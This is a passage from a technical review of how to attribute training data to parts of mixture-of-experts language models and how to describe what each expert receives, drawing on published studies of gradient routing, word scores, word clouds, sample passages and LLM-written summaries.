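The private data can change only the new expert and its router row, so deleting both removes everything the model learned from that data. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert from a combined eight-expert model, the model got worse at writing news, but its other results hardly changed. The frozen public expert is a node that training text reaches without updating.

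The maths dataset affected no other expert, but other data did affect the maths expert's weights. That expert began as a copy of feed-forward blocks trained on a trillion public tokens, and its own training added 50 billion, a twentieth as many.

An optional step for improving the router may weaken the guarantee. Each owner can train a classifier to find public documents that resemble the private data, and these documents then help tune all the router's rows together. The private data therefore affects which public text tunes the other experts' rows, and deleting the owner's expert doesn't undo that tuning. The remaining effect is probably small, but a strict guarantee requires skipping this step.

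While an expert remains in the model, some of its training text may be recoverable. Shi and colleagues gave models 32-token excerpts from 10,000 maths documents and sampled ten continuations of each. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90 per cent similar to the original. The extraction rate was 1.6 per cent for an ordinary model trained on the maths data, 0.7 per cent for FlexOlmo with its maths expert, and 0.1 per cent for a public model not trained on the data.

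The separation lowers performance somewhat. A four-expert FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 points over 24 tasks, against 51.5 for a mixture of experts trained freely on the same data with about twice the computation. With the same computation as FlexOlmo, the freely trained model processed half the data and scored 46.3.

Experts can also come to match domains without being assigned to them. *EMO* (Wang, 2026) reports a training method that produces groups of experts for domains such as maths and code, whereas experts in standard mixtures specialise more in low-level syntax. Researchers observe this specialisation after training, and it doesn't guarantee that only maths text updated the maths group.

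### Restricting which weights an example updates

With gradient routing, an example can pass through a node without updating its weights. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues run every example through the network as usual but multiply parts of its gradient by chosen numbers, called a mask. A mask value of 1 lets the gradient through and 0 blocks it. The developer can therefore choose which region of the network learns from particular data.

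The first experiment used a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstructs the images from them. Digits 0 to 4 could update only the first 16 numbers and digits 5 to 9 only the other 16, with a penalty that kept the numbers small. Additional decoders were trained on one half of the numbers at a time to check the separation. The decoder for the second half reconstructed 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

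Dividing the training data was not enough to produce this result. Cloud and colleagues also found that a network trained only on one group of digits could encode the other group well enough to reconstruct it accurately. The strokes in a 7 are evidently useful for encoding a 1. A node may therefore handle kinds of input that are missing from even a complete list of the examples that updated it.

Masking can also lead a region of a network to respond to data that nobody assigned to it. In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues restricted the updates from predictions of the word "California" to a single number in the hidden states of the middle layers. After training, this number was also associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not assigned to it. They call this absorption. They attribute it to the region developing features that are also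 useful for related text. The model uses those features on that text too, which reduces the training pressure on other regions to learn them.

Absorption helps when labels are incomplete. Cloud and colleagues trained small models on children's stories and tried to confine what the models learned from stories mentioning trees or forests to a reserved region of the network. With gradient routing, deleting that region made these stories harder to predict, even when many of them had no label. They also tested a DEMix model with one expert for labelled forest stories and another for everything else. Unless every forest story had a label, deleting the forest expert improved the model's predictions of forest stories. The other expert had trained on the unlabelled forest stories and on a much larger number of ordinary stories.

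In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that the original procedure, which masks the gradients of a layer's activations, still lets the assigned data update some of the weights that read those activations. Their version blocks the updates to the weights themselves. They tested it on a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with a small part of each layer reserved for Spanish.

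| Training text | Weights it passes through | Weights it updates |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled Spanish | All | Reserved weights and embeddings |
| Labelled English | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| Unlabelled text | All | All |

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero and measured how well the remaining model predicted Spanish. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, was unlabelled and could update any weight. The remaining model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English text and only 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, about 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked. With up to 40 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, the leakage stayed between 0.5 and 2 per cent, and it was higher in smaller models.

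When Shilov and colleagues removed the masks and measured the gradients, Spanish and English text produced updates of similar relative size in the unreserved weights, but those weights retained very little Spanish. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of an update matters as well as its size. Adding up the sizes of the updates from brackets therefore would not tell the researcher with the training log how much expert 5 learned from them.

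They also trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved some of its weights for biology. Here the labels were naturally imperfect, since articles on medicine or chemistry also contain biology. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to match one trained normally. A model that had never trained on biology or the related subjects needed the same amount, while one whose biology knowledge was suppressed after training needed only 13 million. This suggests that little biology remained in the other weights. Both models were small and had no mixture-of-experts layers.

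Cloud and colleagues applied masks to a small mixture of experts, which learned to move around a grid with two kinds of goal square. When a label showed which kind the model had reached, only the matching expert received the update, and the router learned to favour that expert. Unlabelled attempts updated everything. With 5 per cent of attempts labelled, the expert for the desired squares, used alone, performed comparably to other methods with 30 per cent labelled. But performance in their experiments was sensitive to the choice of data, region and mask, so the technique alone does not guarantee a clean division. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) use gradient routing to train modules that a developer can switch on or off to control which knowledge is available in a language model.

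### Networks that name training examples

Provenance networks are meant to give the relevant training examples along with each prediction. In Kayyam and colleagues' design, shared layers process an image and pass the result to two branches. One branch predicts the class. The other has an output for each training image and learns to identify which one the input is. Training minimises the sum of the two branches' losses.

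When given a training image, the second branch can often identify exactly which one it is. On a standard set of handwritten digits, one version identified 98.16 per cent of the training images and classified 99.08 per cent of test images correctly. A new image has no exact match, so the branch returns training images that look similar.

Kayyam and colleagues present these images as the ones most likely to have contributed to the prediction, but the training objective doesn't guarantee that. It rewards the branch for identifying an image, regardless of whether removing that image would change the classifier. The shared layers learn from all the images, including those the branch never returns. An image returned as similar may also belong to a different class from the one predicted. In a version trained on 30 per cent of the digits, the classifier was right on 98.87 per cent of test images,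 but the first training image returned had the correct class for only 79.72 per cent. So for at least 19 per cent of test images, the prediction was correct but the first training image returned showed a different digit.

A single-branch version ties the prediction more strictly to one training image by returning that image and predicting its class, although other examples still shaped the weights that selected it. This version is much less accurate on harder images. On a ten-class task, it classified only 30.3 per cent of test photographs correctly when it learned to identify every training image exactly, compared with 83.16 per cent for a two-branch network. Allowing it to name another image of the same class half the time during training raised its accuracy to 65.1 per cent.

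Size limits both versions. With 60,000 training images, the last layer of the single-branch network needs about 123 million of the network's 129 million weights. A large language model's training data has far too many tokens for each to have its own output, so a developer would have to index a small selection and leave the rest untraceable.

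## Turning a node's examples into a description

Nobody can read everything that reaches a node. If gpt-oss-20b processes 10 million tokens, the average expert in each layer receives 1.25 million of them. The researcher's third premise, that a node's examples share something words can capture, therefore depends on how she condenses those examples. She can count words, draw the counts as a word cloud, pick sample passages, or have a language model write a summary. Each method leaves out something different, and any of them can make it look as if the examples share a subject when most of them don't.

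### Counting words

The simplest description is a list of the words that reach the node most often. In the small record above, node A receives 2,000 of 10,000 word occurrences. "The" occurs 600 times in the whole record and 120 times at node A, so it will be near the top of the list. But it makes up 6 per cent of the words both at node A and in the whole record, so the node receives no more of it than a random fifth of the text would contain. "Invoice" occurs 50 times in the whole record and 40 times at node A, which is 2 per cent of the node's words compared with 0.5 per cent of all words.

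The usual comparison divides a word's share at the node by its base rate, its share of the whole record:

ratio = (a / n) / (c / N)

Here a is the word's count at the node, n the number of words at the node, c the word's count in the record, and N the number of words in the record. The ratio is 1.0 for "the" and 4.0 for "invoice". The most common words at a node don't help much in describing it, because they are common everywhere. The most distinctive words may make up only a small part of what the node receives. For example, the label "invoices" accounts for only 40 of node A's 2,000 words.

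The ratio also has an upper limit, because it equals the share of a word's occurrences that reach the node divided by the node's share of all words. Node A receives 20 per cent of all words, so no ratio there can exceed 5. Any word that occurs only once and reaches node A gets this maximum, so misspellings and rare names would fill the top of a real list.

Two other scores reduce this problem. Tf-idf comes from document search, and here it treats each node's list as one document. If the layer has D nodes and d of them receive the word at least once, the score is:

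tf-idf = a · log(D / d)

Smoothed log-odds compares the odds of the word at the node with its odds elsewhere. Let b be the word's count at all the other nodes and r the number of words there. The method adds S imaginary words to each side, distributed according to the base rates, so that s = S · c / N of them are the word in question:

L = log[(a + s) / (n + S − a − s)] − log[(b + s) / (r + S − b − s)]

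z = L / √(1/(a + s) + 1/(b + s))

The imaginary words prevent zero counts. The second line divides the difference by its approximate standard error, so a word needs enough occurrences to get a high score. The table below uses natural logarithms and S = 1,000. It assumes the layer has five nodes, "the" and "payment" reach all five, and "invoice" reaches node A and one other.

| Word | Count in record | Count at node A | Share of node A | Ratio | Tf-idf | z |
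|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 600 | 120 | 6% | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| payment | 200 | 100 | 5% | 2.5 | 0 | 8.7 |
| invoice | 50 | 40 | 2% | 4.0 | 36.7 | 7.4 |
| Rotterdam | 1 | 1 | 0.05% | 5.0 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

Each score ranks a different word first. Tf-idf gives "payment" a zero because the word reaches every node, even though half of its occurrences go to node A. "Invoice" would also get a zero if its ten other occurrences were spread over all four remaining nodes. A layer has few nodes and a real record has millions of tokens, so most ordinary words will reach every node at some point. Tf-idf is therefore a poor choice here, and smoothed log-odds is a better one. Whichever score researchers use, they should print beside it the share of the node that the words cover, since all four words together cover only 13 per cent of node A.

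Raw counts remain common. *Self-Routing* (Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli, 2026) uses them to describe the experts in a small language model with 12 layers of eight experts. The model's router has no weights of its own and takes the experts' scores directly from chosen numbers in the hidden state. The researchers ran about 4.5 million tokens of web text through the model, assigned each token to its top-ranked expert in every layer, and listed the 20 most frequent tokens for each expert. The model uses two experts per token, so the lists don't count tokens for which an expert ranked second.

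The lists were noisy in the early layers. From the middle layers on, Mohamud and colleagues found groups of punctuation marks and document boundaries, function words, numbers, word continuations and, in late layers, fragments that resemble prefixes. The raw lists don't adjust for how common each token is, so a comma may top a list only because commas are common. Comparing experts partly makes up for this. Expert 0's list contained many punctuation and whitespace tokens, while the lists of several other experts were mostly words and continuations.

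Experts that receive many tokens are harder to describe by distinctive words. The most-used expert in each layer of this model received 37.7 per cent of the tokens on average, and at a node of that size no word's ratio could exceed about 2.7.

The ratio works for larger units as well. Lasy and colleagues apply it to sources of text, comparing the share of an expert's tokens that come from GitHub, for instance, with GitHub's share of the whole collection. They also count each token together with the one before it. Unlike a list of single words, a list of these pairs can separate "river bank" from "central bank", but it misses any context further back.

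### What a word cloud shows and hides

A word cloud prints the words at different sizes according to their counts or scores. Barron and Whitehead, in *Visualizing Stacked Autoencoder Language Learning*, drew one for each hidden node of a network that learned to compress documents. In their clouds, a word's size showed how much it contributed to the node's activation. They first trained a tiny network on 41 words: days, months, basketball teams and American football teams. Each of the four nodes in its first hidden layer had a cloud containing one of these groups. In the second layer, one node combined the two sports and the other combined days and months.

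The word clouds were less clear for a network with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. One node's cloud mixed compass directions with "british" and "world". Barron and Whitehead had already removed very common words such as "the", which is a crude substitute for comparing each word with its base rate. They also warn that word sizes can be compared only within a single cloud. A word in large type at one node may be rarer there than a word in small type at another.

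Their network received each document as an unordered collection of words, so a word cloud omitted no ordering information that the network had used. Language models do use word order, which a cloud leaves out. A cloud for expert 5 might show a huge closing bracket, but not whether the bracket ended a simple formula or a deeply nested one. Clouds also merge different uses of a word, such as the two senses of "bank" in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*.

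A word cloud also doesn't show how much of a node's text its largest words cover. If the researcher scales node A's cloud by z, "payment" and "invoice" will dominate it, even though they make up only 7 per cent of the node's words. The same cloud could represent a node that receives nothing else.

Drawing a separate word cloud for each node can also make the words look more neatly divided among the nodes than they are. In *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that a typical input word changed almost every hidden unit and that a unit could respond strongly to a whole set of words. They therefore grouped the units and the words at the same time, drew a cloud for each group of words, and placed it near the units most related to it. Experts also share words. In gpt-oss-20b, every word belongs in at least four of a layer's clouds.

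### Asking people to judge word clouds

*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) tested whether people could use word clouds to find faulty parts of text classifiers, which were networks without routers. Each network had 30 features, numbers that the last layer combines into a score for each class. A feature responds to sequences of two, three or four words. Its cloud showed the sequences from the training texts that had determined its value, with stronger responses in larger type. One cloud included "love love", "love my" and "loves his".

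The procedure had four steps:

1. Show each cloud to ten crowdworkers and ask which class it fits, such as positive or negative reviews.
2. Compare their answers with the class that the feature supports in the network.
3. Disable the features that fail the comparison by setting their weights in the last layer to zero.
4. Retrain the last layer on the original data.

In a preliminary experiment, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tested whether the crowdworkers' ratings reflected how useful the features were. They trained networks on 500 restaurant reviews and sorted each network's features into three groups of ten by the crowdworkers' scores. They measured performance by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted cases that are right) and recall (the share of real cases the network finds), averaged over the classes. With all their features, the networks averaged 0.732. Disabling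 the ten best-rated features reduced this to 0.676, and disabling the middle ten reduced it to 0.710. Disabling the ten worst-rated features raised it to 0.743, a gain smaller than the variation between networks. The three groups ranked in the same order on a task with four product categories, although even the worst-rated features were slightly useful there.

The main experiments used flawed training data, and in two of them the flaw was gender bias. Each bias gap in the table is the absolute difference between the error rate on texts mentioning men and the overall error rate, plus the same difference for texts mentioning women, so lower is better.

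| Task | Features disabled, of 30 | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse | 11.3 | False-positive gap | 0.250 | 0.163 |
| Surgeon or nurse | 11.3 | False-negative gap | 0.338 | 0.149 |
| Abusive or not | 12 | False-positive gap | 0.232 | 0.303 |
| Abusive or not | 12 | False-negative gap | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| Christianity or atheism, newsgroup posts | 14.3 | F1 | 0.853 | 0.828 |
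| Christianity or atheism, web pages | 14.3 | F1 | 0.731 | 0.799 |

The religion networks had trained only on newsgroup posts and had learned to associate names such as Keith and Schneider with atheism. People could see these names in the word clouds and recognize that they are not evidence of atheism. Without those features, the networks did slightly worse on the newsgroups but better on web pages by other writers. Networks trained on clothing reviews had no such obvious flaw, and removing features improved their results on other kinds of reviews by less than one percentage point.

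The gender gaps widened on the abuse task. Many features responded to sequences that were both abusive and about women. Crowdworkers could reasonably judge the word clouds for these features relevant to abuse, so the features stayed. One annotator then disabled every feature whose prominent sequences included gendered words, 18 of the 30 on average. Disabling a feature that combines a useful pattern with a harmful one removes both. The gaps fell to 0.205 and 0.184, but F1 also fell, from 0.783 to 0.743.

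The study is good evidence that people can learn something from word clouds, but its task was easier than describing an expert. The crowdworkers chose from a short list of classes, and no such list exists for a language model's experts. The main experiments also compared the edited networks only with the originals, not with networks that had the same number of features removed at random.

The result also depended on how the word clouds represented the features. For a network that reads texts word by word, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues had to build the clouds from individually relevant words. Disabling the middle-rated group of features then lowered F1 slightly more than disabling the best-rated group. They suspect that these clouds misrepresented the features.

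They also point out that clouds made from training data can expose sensitive text to the people who judge them. The risk is greater with sample passages, which may contain whole sentences from a private document.

### Choosing sample passages

Passages show the word order and context that word counts leave out. But a person will read perhaps 20 of an expert's 1.25 million passages, so the description depends heavily on how those 20 are chosen.

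Only random selection gives passages that represent the whole list. If half of a random sample is brackets, about half of the node's tokens probably are too. But a random sample can miss small groups. If 2 per cent of a node's tokens are "invoice", the chance that 20 random passages contain none of them is 0.98²⁰, or 67 per cent. The researcher would need about 150 passages to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

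Alternatively, she can take the passages with the highest routing weights, as Lasy and colleagues do in one of the methods they compare. These are often easier to interpret, but a high weight doesn't necessarily mean a close match. The softmax makes each weight depend on the other experts' scores, so a token can have a weight of 0.9 at expert 5 simply because its scores for all the other experts are low.

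A third option is to rank examples by the size of the expert's weighted output, as Herbst and colleagues do. This is the nearest equivalent to ranking inputs by a neuron's activation. It reflects what the expert does more than what reaches it. Any such ranking shows only the extreme cases, and a pattern among them may not hold for the rest.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, documented this error in BERT, a dense language model from Google. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model and ranked the sentences in each collection by the values of individual neurons in the last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one Wikipedia collection began with dates and described historical events. The top sentences from novels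 described characters pulling out a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie. A description based on only one collection would have been clear but misleading.

To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. The annotators did not know whether a set contained top-ranked or random sentences.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did |
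|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four collections. The random directions, which are arbitrary combinations of neurons, produced patterns just as often. A clear pattern among a neuron's top sentences is therefore no evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit.

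Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion partly by how BERT's hidden states are arranged. Similar sentences have similar hidden states, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to come from the same cluster and resemble one another. The four collections also occupy different regions, so the furthest cluster differs between collections.

Experts have an advantage over neurons because an expert's list of examples has definite members, so a researcher can sample from it at random. Reading only the examples with the highest routing weights loses much of this advantage, since brackets might fill the top of expert 5's list while surnames make up most of the rest. Taking some passages from each range of weights would reveal the surnames. The choice of text still matters with random sampling, because an expert that receives brackets from scientific papers may receive something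 quite different from novels. The researcher should therefore describe expert 5 separately on at least two collections of text and check whether the descriptions agree.

### Summaries by a language model

A language model can read hundreds of passages and write a paragraph about them. Lasy and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 to do this, with several prompts. For word lists, they asked the model what pattern best describes the words and told it not to list possible explanations. This assumes that the list has a single pattern, but whether it does is part of what the researcher wants to find out.

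Their prompt for passages makes fewer assumptions. It works as follows:

1. Give the model passages from the text, with double angle brackets around the tokens that the expert received.
2. Add contrasting passages in which a similar token did not go to the expert.
3. Ask for the context that distinguishes the two sets, not a list of tokens. One example in the prompt is an opening bracket that immediately follows a function name in Python code.
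4. Tell the model to merge passages that show the same pattern and to describe unrelated patterns separately.
5. Tell it to report that there is no specific pattern if it finds none.

The contrasting passages serve the same purpose as the base rate in word counts. Without them, a model could accurately describe expert 5 as receiving punctuation in grammatical English text, but that description would also fit every other expert.

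The description depends on what the researcher contrasts the node's examples with. If she contrasts expert 5's brackets with random prose, "closing brackets in formulas" is enough to separate the two sets. If she contrasts them with closing brackets that went to other experts, the model has to identify what distinguishes expert 5's brackets, perhaps deep nesting. She can use both, since the random contrast is better for describing the node's overall input and the matched contrast is better for finding what decides the route.

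Lasy and colleagues' full method, RouterInterp, matches the contrasts by meaning instead of by token. It groups the passages by sparse autoencoder features, so one group might consist of passages about injuries. For each group, the model receives passages that reached the expert and passages that did not. Each expert has up to 45 groups, and its description gets longer as groups are added.

The main danger of a written summary is that the model may invent a theme, as people also do. In the BERT study, at least one annotator found a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets. Although the prompt includes a warning that an invented pattern counts as a failure, the model may still invent one. The researcher can check for this by running the same prompt on passages drawn at random from the whole record. If the model confidently reports a theme there too, its summary of expert 5 is weak evidence. She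 should also test the summary's predictions on passages the model has not seen.

Lasy and colleagues publish the description of a randomly selected expert, number 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b. It lists four contexts:

- injuries and medical conditions, with fragments such as "bruis", "blister" and "infarct"
- technical and structured writing, including code, mathematics, legal citations, medical terms and punctuation
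- the final parts of brand names, company names and technical terms
- electronic components, such as "diode", "resistor" and "rectifier"

The supporting passages include "Her face was bruised", the company name "Leica Microsystems GmbH" and a mention of "diode D1" from a technical text. Single words would have been enough to find the injuries and the components, but the brand names are easier to recognise in passages because fragments such as "itz" from "Leitz" mean little alone.

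The model is prompted to avoid numbered lists and vague categories such as "technical text", but the published description contains both. "Technical and structured writing" covers so many kinds of text that it rules out little. The description also doesn't give the size of each group. If expert 2 receives an average share of tokens, it processes one in eight, and words for bruises and diodes are far too rare to account for much of that. Like "invoice" at node A, they may be highly distinctive while covering few tokens.

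### One node in four forms

The following descriptions of node A are invented but consistent with the counts above. The four sample passages come from a random selection, with the routed word in bold.

| Form | Description of node A |
|---|---|
| Word list, ordered by z | payment, invoice, overdue, balance |
| Word cloud | "payment" in the largest type, "invoice" slightly smaller, "overdue" and "balance" smaller still |
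| Sample passages | "the **payment** is now two weeks late"; "she left **the** station before noon"; "his train was an **hour** behind schedule"; "a small **garden** with two apple trees" |
| Written summary | Words in passages about missed deadlines, especially unpaid invoices and late trains. Much of the remaining input is ordinary prose with no evident common subject. |

The word list and the cloud suggest bookkeeping. The passage about the train suggests that lateness may matter more than money. The counts could not show this because "hour" and "train" are common elsewhere. The garden and station examples show that much of the node's input fits neither idea.

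Contrasting passages could help to decide whether bookkeeping or lateness better describes node A. Suppose the ten occurrences of "invoice" that went to the other node all came from passages about invoices paid on time. This would support lateness. The word list couldn't provide this evidence, because it would be the same if those ten passages had been about late payments. A researcher who had only the word list would have called node A the bookkeeping node.

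## Whether a node's examples have one subject

The summary of node A mentioned unpaid invoices, late trains and much prose with no clear subject. The researcher's third premise, that a node's examples share something that can be described in words, may be false for this node. Researchers disagree about how often the premise is true of experts in real models, partly because they mean different things by "specialised".

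### Three claims about an expert

| Claim | Condition | What expert 5's list might contain |
|---|---|---|
| One domain | Nearly all its tokens come from text on one topic or of one kind | Brackets, letters and ordinary words, nearly all from mathematics papers |
| One class of tokens | Nearly all its tokens share a property that a reader could recognise from the token alone, whatever the text is about | Closing brackets from papers, code and recipes |
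| A union of unrelated small groups | A reader could describe each of several groups, but any description that covers them all also covers much of what other experts receive | Closing brackets, surnames and days of the week |

The researcher has to decide what "nearly all" means, say 90 per cent, before she reads the list. The union claim refers to other experts because any list fits some description if the description is broad enough. For example, "pieces of text" covers brackets, surnames and days of the week, but it also covers every other expert's examples.

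One expert can satisfy two of these claims, for example by receiving only closing brackets from mathematics papers. Different experts in the same layer can satisfy different claims. The descriptions that Lasy and colleagues generated often fit the union claim. Besides the expert for injuries and electronic components, they mention one that receives spices and herbs as well as C and C++ preprocessor directives, which are instructions for preparing code before it is compiled.

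### What the early studies counted

Shazeer and colleagues, who designed the modern sparse layer in 2017, printed the words around the tokens that received the highest weights at a few experts in a translation model. One expert received the word "a" when it introduced the object of a verb phrase about importance or leadership. Lewis, Bhosale and colleagues (2021), in *BASE Layers*, listed the most frequent previous input token for selected experts. They found that the input token at a position often indicated which expert would process that position. Zoph and colleagues' *ST-MoE* (2022) also examined which individual tokens went to which experts. According to Lasy and colleagues, specialisation varied dramatically in the 2021 and 2022 studies.

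In 2024, the developers of Mixtral, an open model with eight experts per layer, calculated what share of each expert's tokens came from each part of the Pile, such as physics papers or code. They found little difference between experts and concluded that the routing followed syntax more than topic. Wang and colleagues suspect that the experts differed little because Mixtral's training probably began with copies of a single dense network.

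*OpenMoE* reported a similar result in the same year. According to Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, *OpenMoE* compared routing across topics, languages and tasks and found no coherent pattern. It did find experts that favoured special characters or auxiliary verbs, and it described this specialisation as context-independent. That description conflicts with what Wang and colleagues saw when they put "apple" in two different texts. They attribute the difference to insufficient training of the earlier model.

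Muennighoff and colleagues measured specialisation by both domain and vocabulary in OLMoE. Their measure for domains is the share of a domain's tokens for which the router selects the expert:

domain specialisation = (tokens from the domain that reach the expert) / (all tokens from the domain)

In *MoE Lens*, Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2025) measured how DeepSeekMoE routes tokens from different domains. The model selects 6 of 64 experts per token in each layer, so if routing were even, every expert would receive about 9.4 per cent of any domain's tokens. For each domain, a few experts received far more than this, while most showed little activity specific to any domain.

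An expert can score high on this measure without satisfying the one-domain claim. For example, an expert that received 30 per cent of the tokens in each of English, French and code would exceed 9.4 per cent in every domain but favour none of them. Several studies that Wang and colleagues cite found a small core of experts that handles most of the routing in every domain. To test the one-domain claim, a researcher instead needs to know what share of the expert's own input comes from the domain.

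### An exact word list with no theme

In *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021) replaced the trained router with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns any token into a number. That number determines which weights process the token. They compared several kinds of hash and found that balanced, random assignments based on the most local information worked best. Hashes that used longer-range context or learned clusters of tokens did worse.

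Suppose such a model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and eight experts, with 4,000 tokens assigned to each at random. Expert 5 might always receive "invoice", "Tuesday" and the closing bracket. A list of its 4,000 tokens would correctly predict every assignment to it in any new text, but the tokens have nothing in common except their expert. The researcher's third premise fails completely here, even though she has a perfect description of the routing.

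Word scores would not reveal the problem, because every occurrence of a listed word reaches expert 5, so every listed word has the maximum possible ratio to its base rate. A language model asked to summarise the list might still report a theme, since 4,000 random tokens will include some months, surnames and pieces of code.

Hash routing also weakens the argument that, because mixtures of experts work well, their experts must have sensible subjects. Roller and colleagues found that their hash-routed models matched or outperformed Switch Transformers and *BASE Layers*, both of which learn their routing. At least in those comparisons, a model could perform well with experts that had no subject.

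### Testing whether meaning affects the route

A trained router receives the hidden state, so it can respond to more than the token. The comparisons of "apple" and "bank" suggested that it does, but each involved only one word. Olson and colleagues tested this on about 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, used either in the same sense or in two different ones. For example, people carry camping gear, while sound carries over water. The prompt asked the model to define the word in its context, then began the answer with that word. The researchers counted the experts that the two uses shared in each layer.

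Some overlap occurs by chance. If a router picks k of N experts at random, two tokens will share k²/N on average. Olson and colleagues therefore scored an overlap of o experts as:

score = (o − k²/N) / (k − k²/N)

Random routing scores 0 on average, and identical sets of experts score 1. DeepSeek-R1 selects 8 of 256 experts, so two sets would share 0.25 experts on average by chance, and two sets that share four experts would score about 0.48. Mixtral selects 2 of 8, so two sets that share one expert would score 0.33.

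A second experiment replaced only one word in a sentence. For example, "glorious" in a sentence about a show became either the near-synonym "splendid" or the less similar "notable".

In all six models, the overlap was significantly higher when the meaning stayed the same. The differences were small, a few hundredths on this scale, and were largest in the middle layers. They tended to increase with model size.

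Sentences that use a word in the same sense may also share a topic, so the first experiment alone could not separate the effect of sense from that of topic. The substitution experiment avoids this problem because the rest of the sentence doesn't change. Asking for a definition may have made meaning matter more than it would in ordinary text, but the results are still good evidence that the token alone doesn't determine the route. They don't show that any expert has one subject, because a router could distinguish two senses of "carry" perfectly and send one of them to an expert that also receives surnames.

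### Routing by similarity to an anchor

Some researchers have tried to make the router itself easier to read. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* describes a router that gives each expert a trained vector, called an anchor, and scores a token by the angle between its hidden state h and the anchor aᵢ:

rᵢ = τ (h · aᵢ) / (‖h‖ ‖aᵢ‖)

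Here τ is a trained number that controls how sharply the router distinguishes between experts. An ordinary router also multiplies h by one vector per expert, but the cosine score ignores the lengths of both vectors, so an expert can't score higher just because its vector is longer.

The researchers trained small models, with 256 experts in each of four layers, on Wikipedia text. Some experts' top tokens seem to fit a narrow label. One expert's were "tropical", "Hurricane", "storm" and "cyclone", and another's were superlatives such as "most", "best" and "largest". A third list contained "school", "football", "students" and "college", which need a broader label.

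To test whether the anchors were responsible, the researchers trained matching models with ordinary routers. Three language models rated the coherence of each expert's ten most distinctive tokens from 1 to 10. They rated 2,041 experts, with no information about which type of router each came from.

| Rating model | Mean with anchors | Mean with ordinary routers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.32 | 7.20 |
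| GPT-5.2-Codex | 6.86 | 6.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.95 | 5.76 |

The differences are negligible, and the researchers conclude that training choices such as load balancing matter more than the type of router. They claim the advantage of anchors is that a reader can trace each decision to a similarity score. That score measures how close a token is to an anchor, but the anchor is a list of numbers without known meanings, so the reader still has to work out what the token and the anchor have in common.

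The three raters classified 44 to 54 per cent of the experts as syntactic, meaning that these experts' tokens were mostly punctuation, suffixes or function words. They judged 18 to 37 per cent to be organised by topic and the rest to be mixed. This suggests that the token-class claim fits about half the experts in these models, if the ten tokens are typical of what the experts receive.

A node's examples may not have one subject. The researchers ranked tokens by pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm of the ratio between a word's share at the node and its base rate. Words with a high ratio can cover very little of a node's input, as "invoice" did at node A. In the record for the sentence about a film released in December 1995, the expert for months received "December" but was also the second choice for "positive", with a weight of 0.19.

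### Why unrelated groups might share an expert

Lasy and colleagues call the union claim the superposed specialisation hypothesis, after superposition, the storage of several features in the same neurons. They give two arguments for expecting experts to work similarly.

Their argument from interference has four steps:

1. Two features can share the same weights with little confusion if they rarely occur together.
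2. Features from unrelated kinds of text rarely occur together.
3. Each expert has to handle many kinds of input with a limited number of weights.
4. Training therefore favours routers that send unrelated kinds of input to the same expert.

Lasy and colleagues take the first step from research on neurons, mainly Elhage and colleagues' *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), and apply it to experts by analogy. The second step is plausible, since few tokens concern both bruises and diodes. The conclusion is less secure because the argument covers only the interference caused by putting related inputs together and omits a benefit of doing so. An expert that handles all French text can use what it has learned about French grammar for every French sentence, whereas an expert for French verbs and electronic components has less to reuse. The argument doesn't establish that the interference outweighs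 this benefit.

In a toy model, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) found that individual experts mixed fewer features than an equivalent dense network. Lasy and colleagues reply that this finding concerns the experts' weights, not the routing. An expert could store its features separately even if the router sent it features from unrelated subjects.

Their other argument concerns the load-balancing loss:

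1. The loss penalises uneven use of the experts within some group of tokens.
2. If the group is small, its tokens come from only a few domains.
3. Even use then requires the router to spread each domain's tokens over many experts.
4. Each expert therefore receives tokens from many domains.

Suppose the group is a single Korean document and the layer uses four of its 32 experts per token. If the router reserved four experts for Korean, each would get 25 per cent of the selections, eight times its even share. The loss would push the router to use the other 28 experts too.

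Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, tested this argument directly. They trained small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts, including Korean, Thai and Arabic. The models had one layer of 32 experts and used four per token. For each expert, the researchers found the language that supplied the largest share of its tokens, and averaged these shares over all experts:

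routing purity = (1/n) Σ (largest share of expert i's tokens from one language)

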